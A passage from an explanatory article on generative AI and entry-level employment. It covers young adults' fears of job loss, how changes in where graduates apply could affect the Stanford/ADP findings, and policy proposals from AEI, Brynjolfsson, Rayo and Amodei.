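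Fortune republished the results under a headline that began *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026), but the article doesn't mention any such prediction.

### What graduates expect

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of U.S. adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. This was the steepest rise of any age group, according to *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026). For the first time, a majority of young adults (55%) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

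Workers' fears of losing jobs to AI are much greater than the losses they report. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. In Dixon's survey, about 3% said they had lost a job to it in the previous three and a half years. Times Higher Education cites a British report that students and graduates often overestimate how soon and how widely automation will affect them. In the same report, 27% of undergraduates said their education was not preparing them "very well" for a future with AI.

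These opinions don't show whether students have changed their degree subject or applied for different jobs. Showing that would require figures on enrolment by subject and applications by occupation.

Such changes could also affect the Stanford results. If graduates read that AI is eliminating junior accounting jobs and apply elsewhere, the number of young accountants could fall even if firms want to hire as many as before. The ADP records count only filled jobs, so the gap would widen just as if employers had cut back.

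Students choosing different degree subjects can't explain much of the gap so far, because most of those who started a four-year degree in autumn 2025 will graduate in 2029. Changes in where graduates apply could affect the gap within months.

### Policy proposals

Three days after the study came out, *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used it to argue for changes to tax, education and labour-market data. The post calls AI a likely cause of graduates' difficulties, but notes that the 2022 starting point, the mix of firms in the ADP data and the missing job titles could all affect the results.

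Brynjolfsson's tax proposal would remove incentives for companies to automate work instead of helping people do it. US employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages but not on software. A junior employee on a $50,000 salary therefore costs $53,825, and a company could save money by replacing that person with software that costs $52,000, even though the software costs more than the salary.

Equal tax treatment would remove that advantage, but it would bring back few entry-level jobs if those jobs disappeared mainly because of higher interest rates or remote work. A tax that applied only to automation would also be hard to design, because the same chatbot can replace one employee and help another.

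AEI recommends teaching students to use AI and work well with other people, alongside technical skills. It presents the study as evidence about people with four-year degrees, but a reform limited to universities would miss the many young customer service representatives without a degree of that kind. Business Today reports that Brynjolfsson also wants more investment in education and training, and for companies to judge AI by what it helps employees achieve rather than how many jobs it saves.

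For apprenticeships, Rayo suggests grants and loans for trainees. These would address the loss of entry-level training more directly, but the proposal comes from a theoretical model rather than the ADP results.

Amodei has proposed wage insurance and a universal basic income, according to Lichtenberg. Wage insurance usually tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. It would do little for a graduate who has not yet been hired, because there is no earlier wage to compare with. That graduate would receive a basic income, but it would not provide the experience of a first job.

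Better data would be useful whatever the cause of the decline. AEI called for an early-warning system to show schools and students which skills and jobs AI is most likely to automate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research have since built part of such a system, a monthly dashboard that tracks employment by age and occupation but not the skills employers want.
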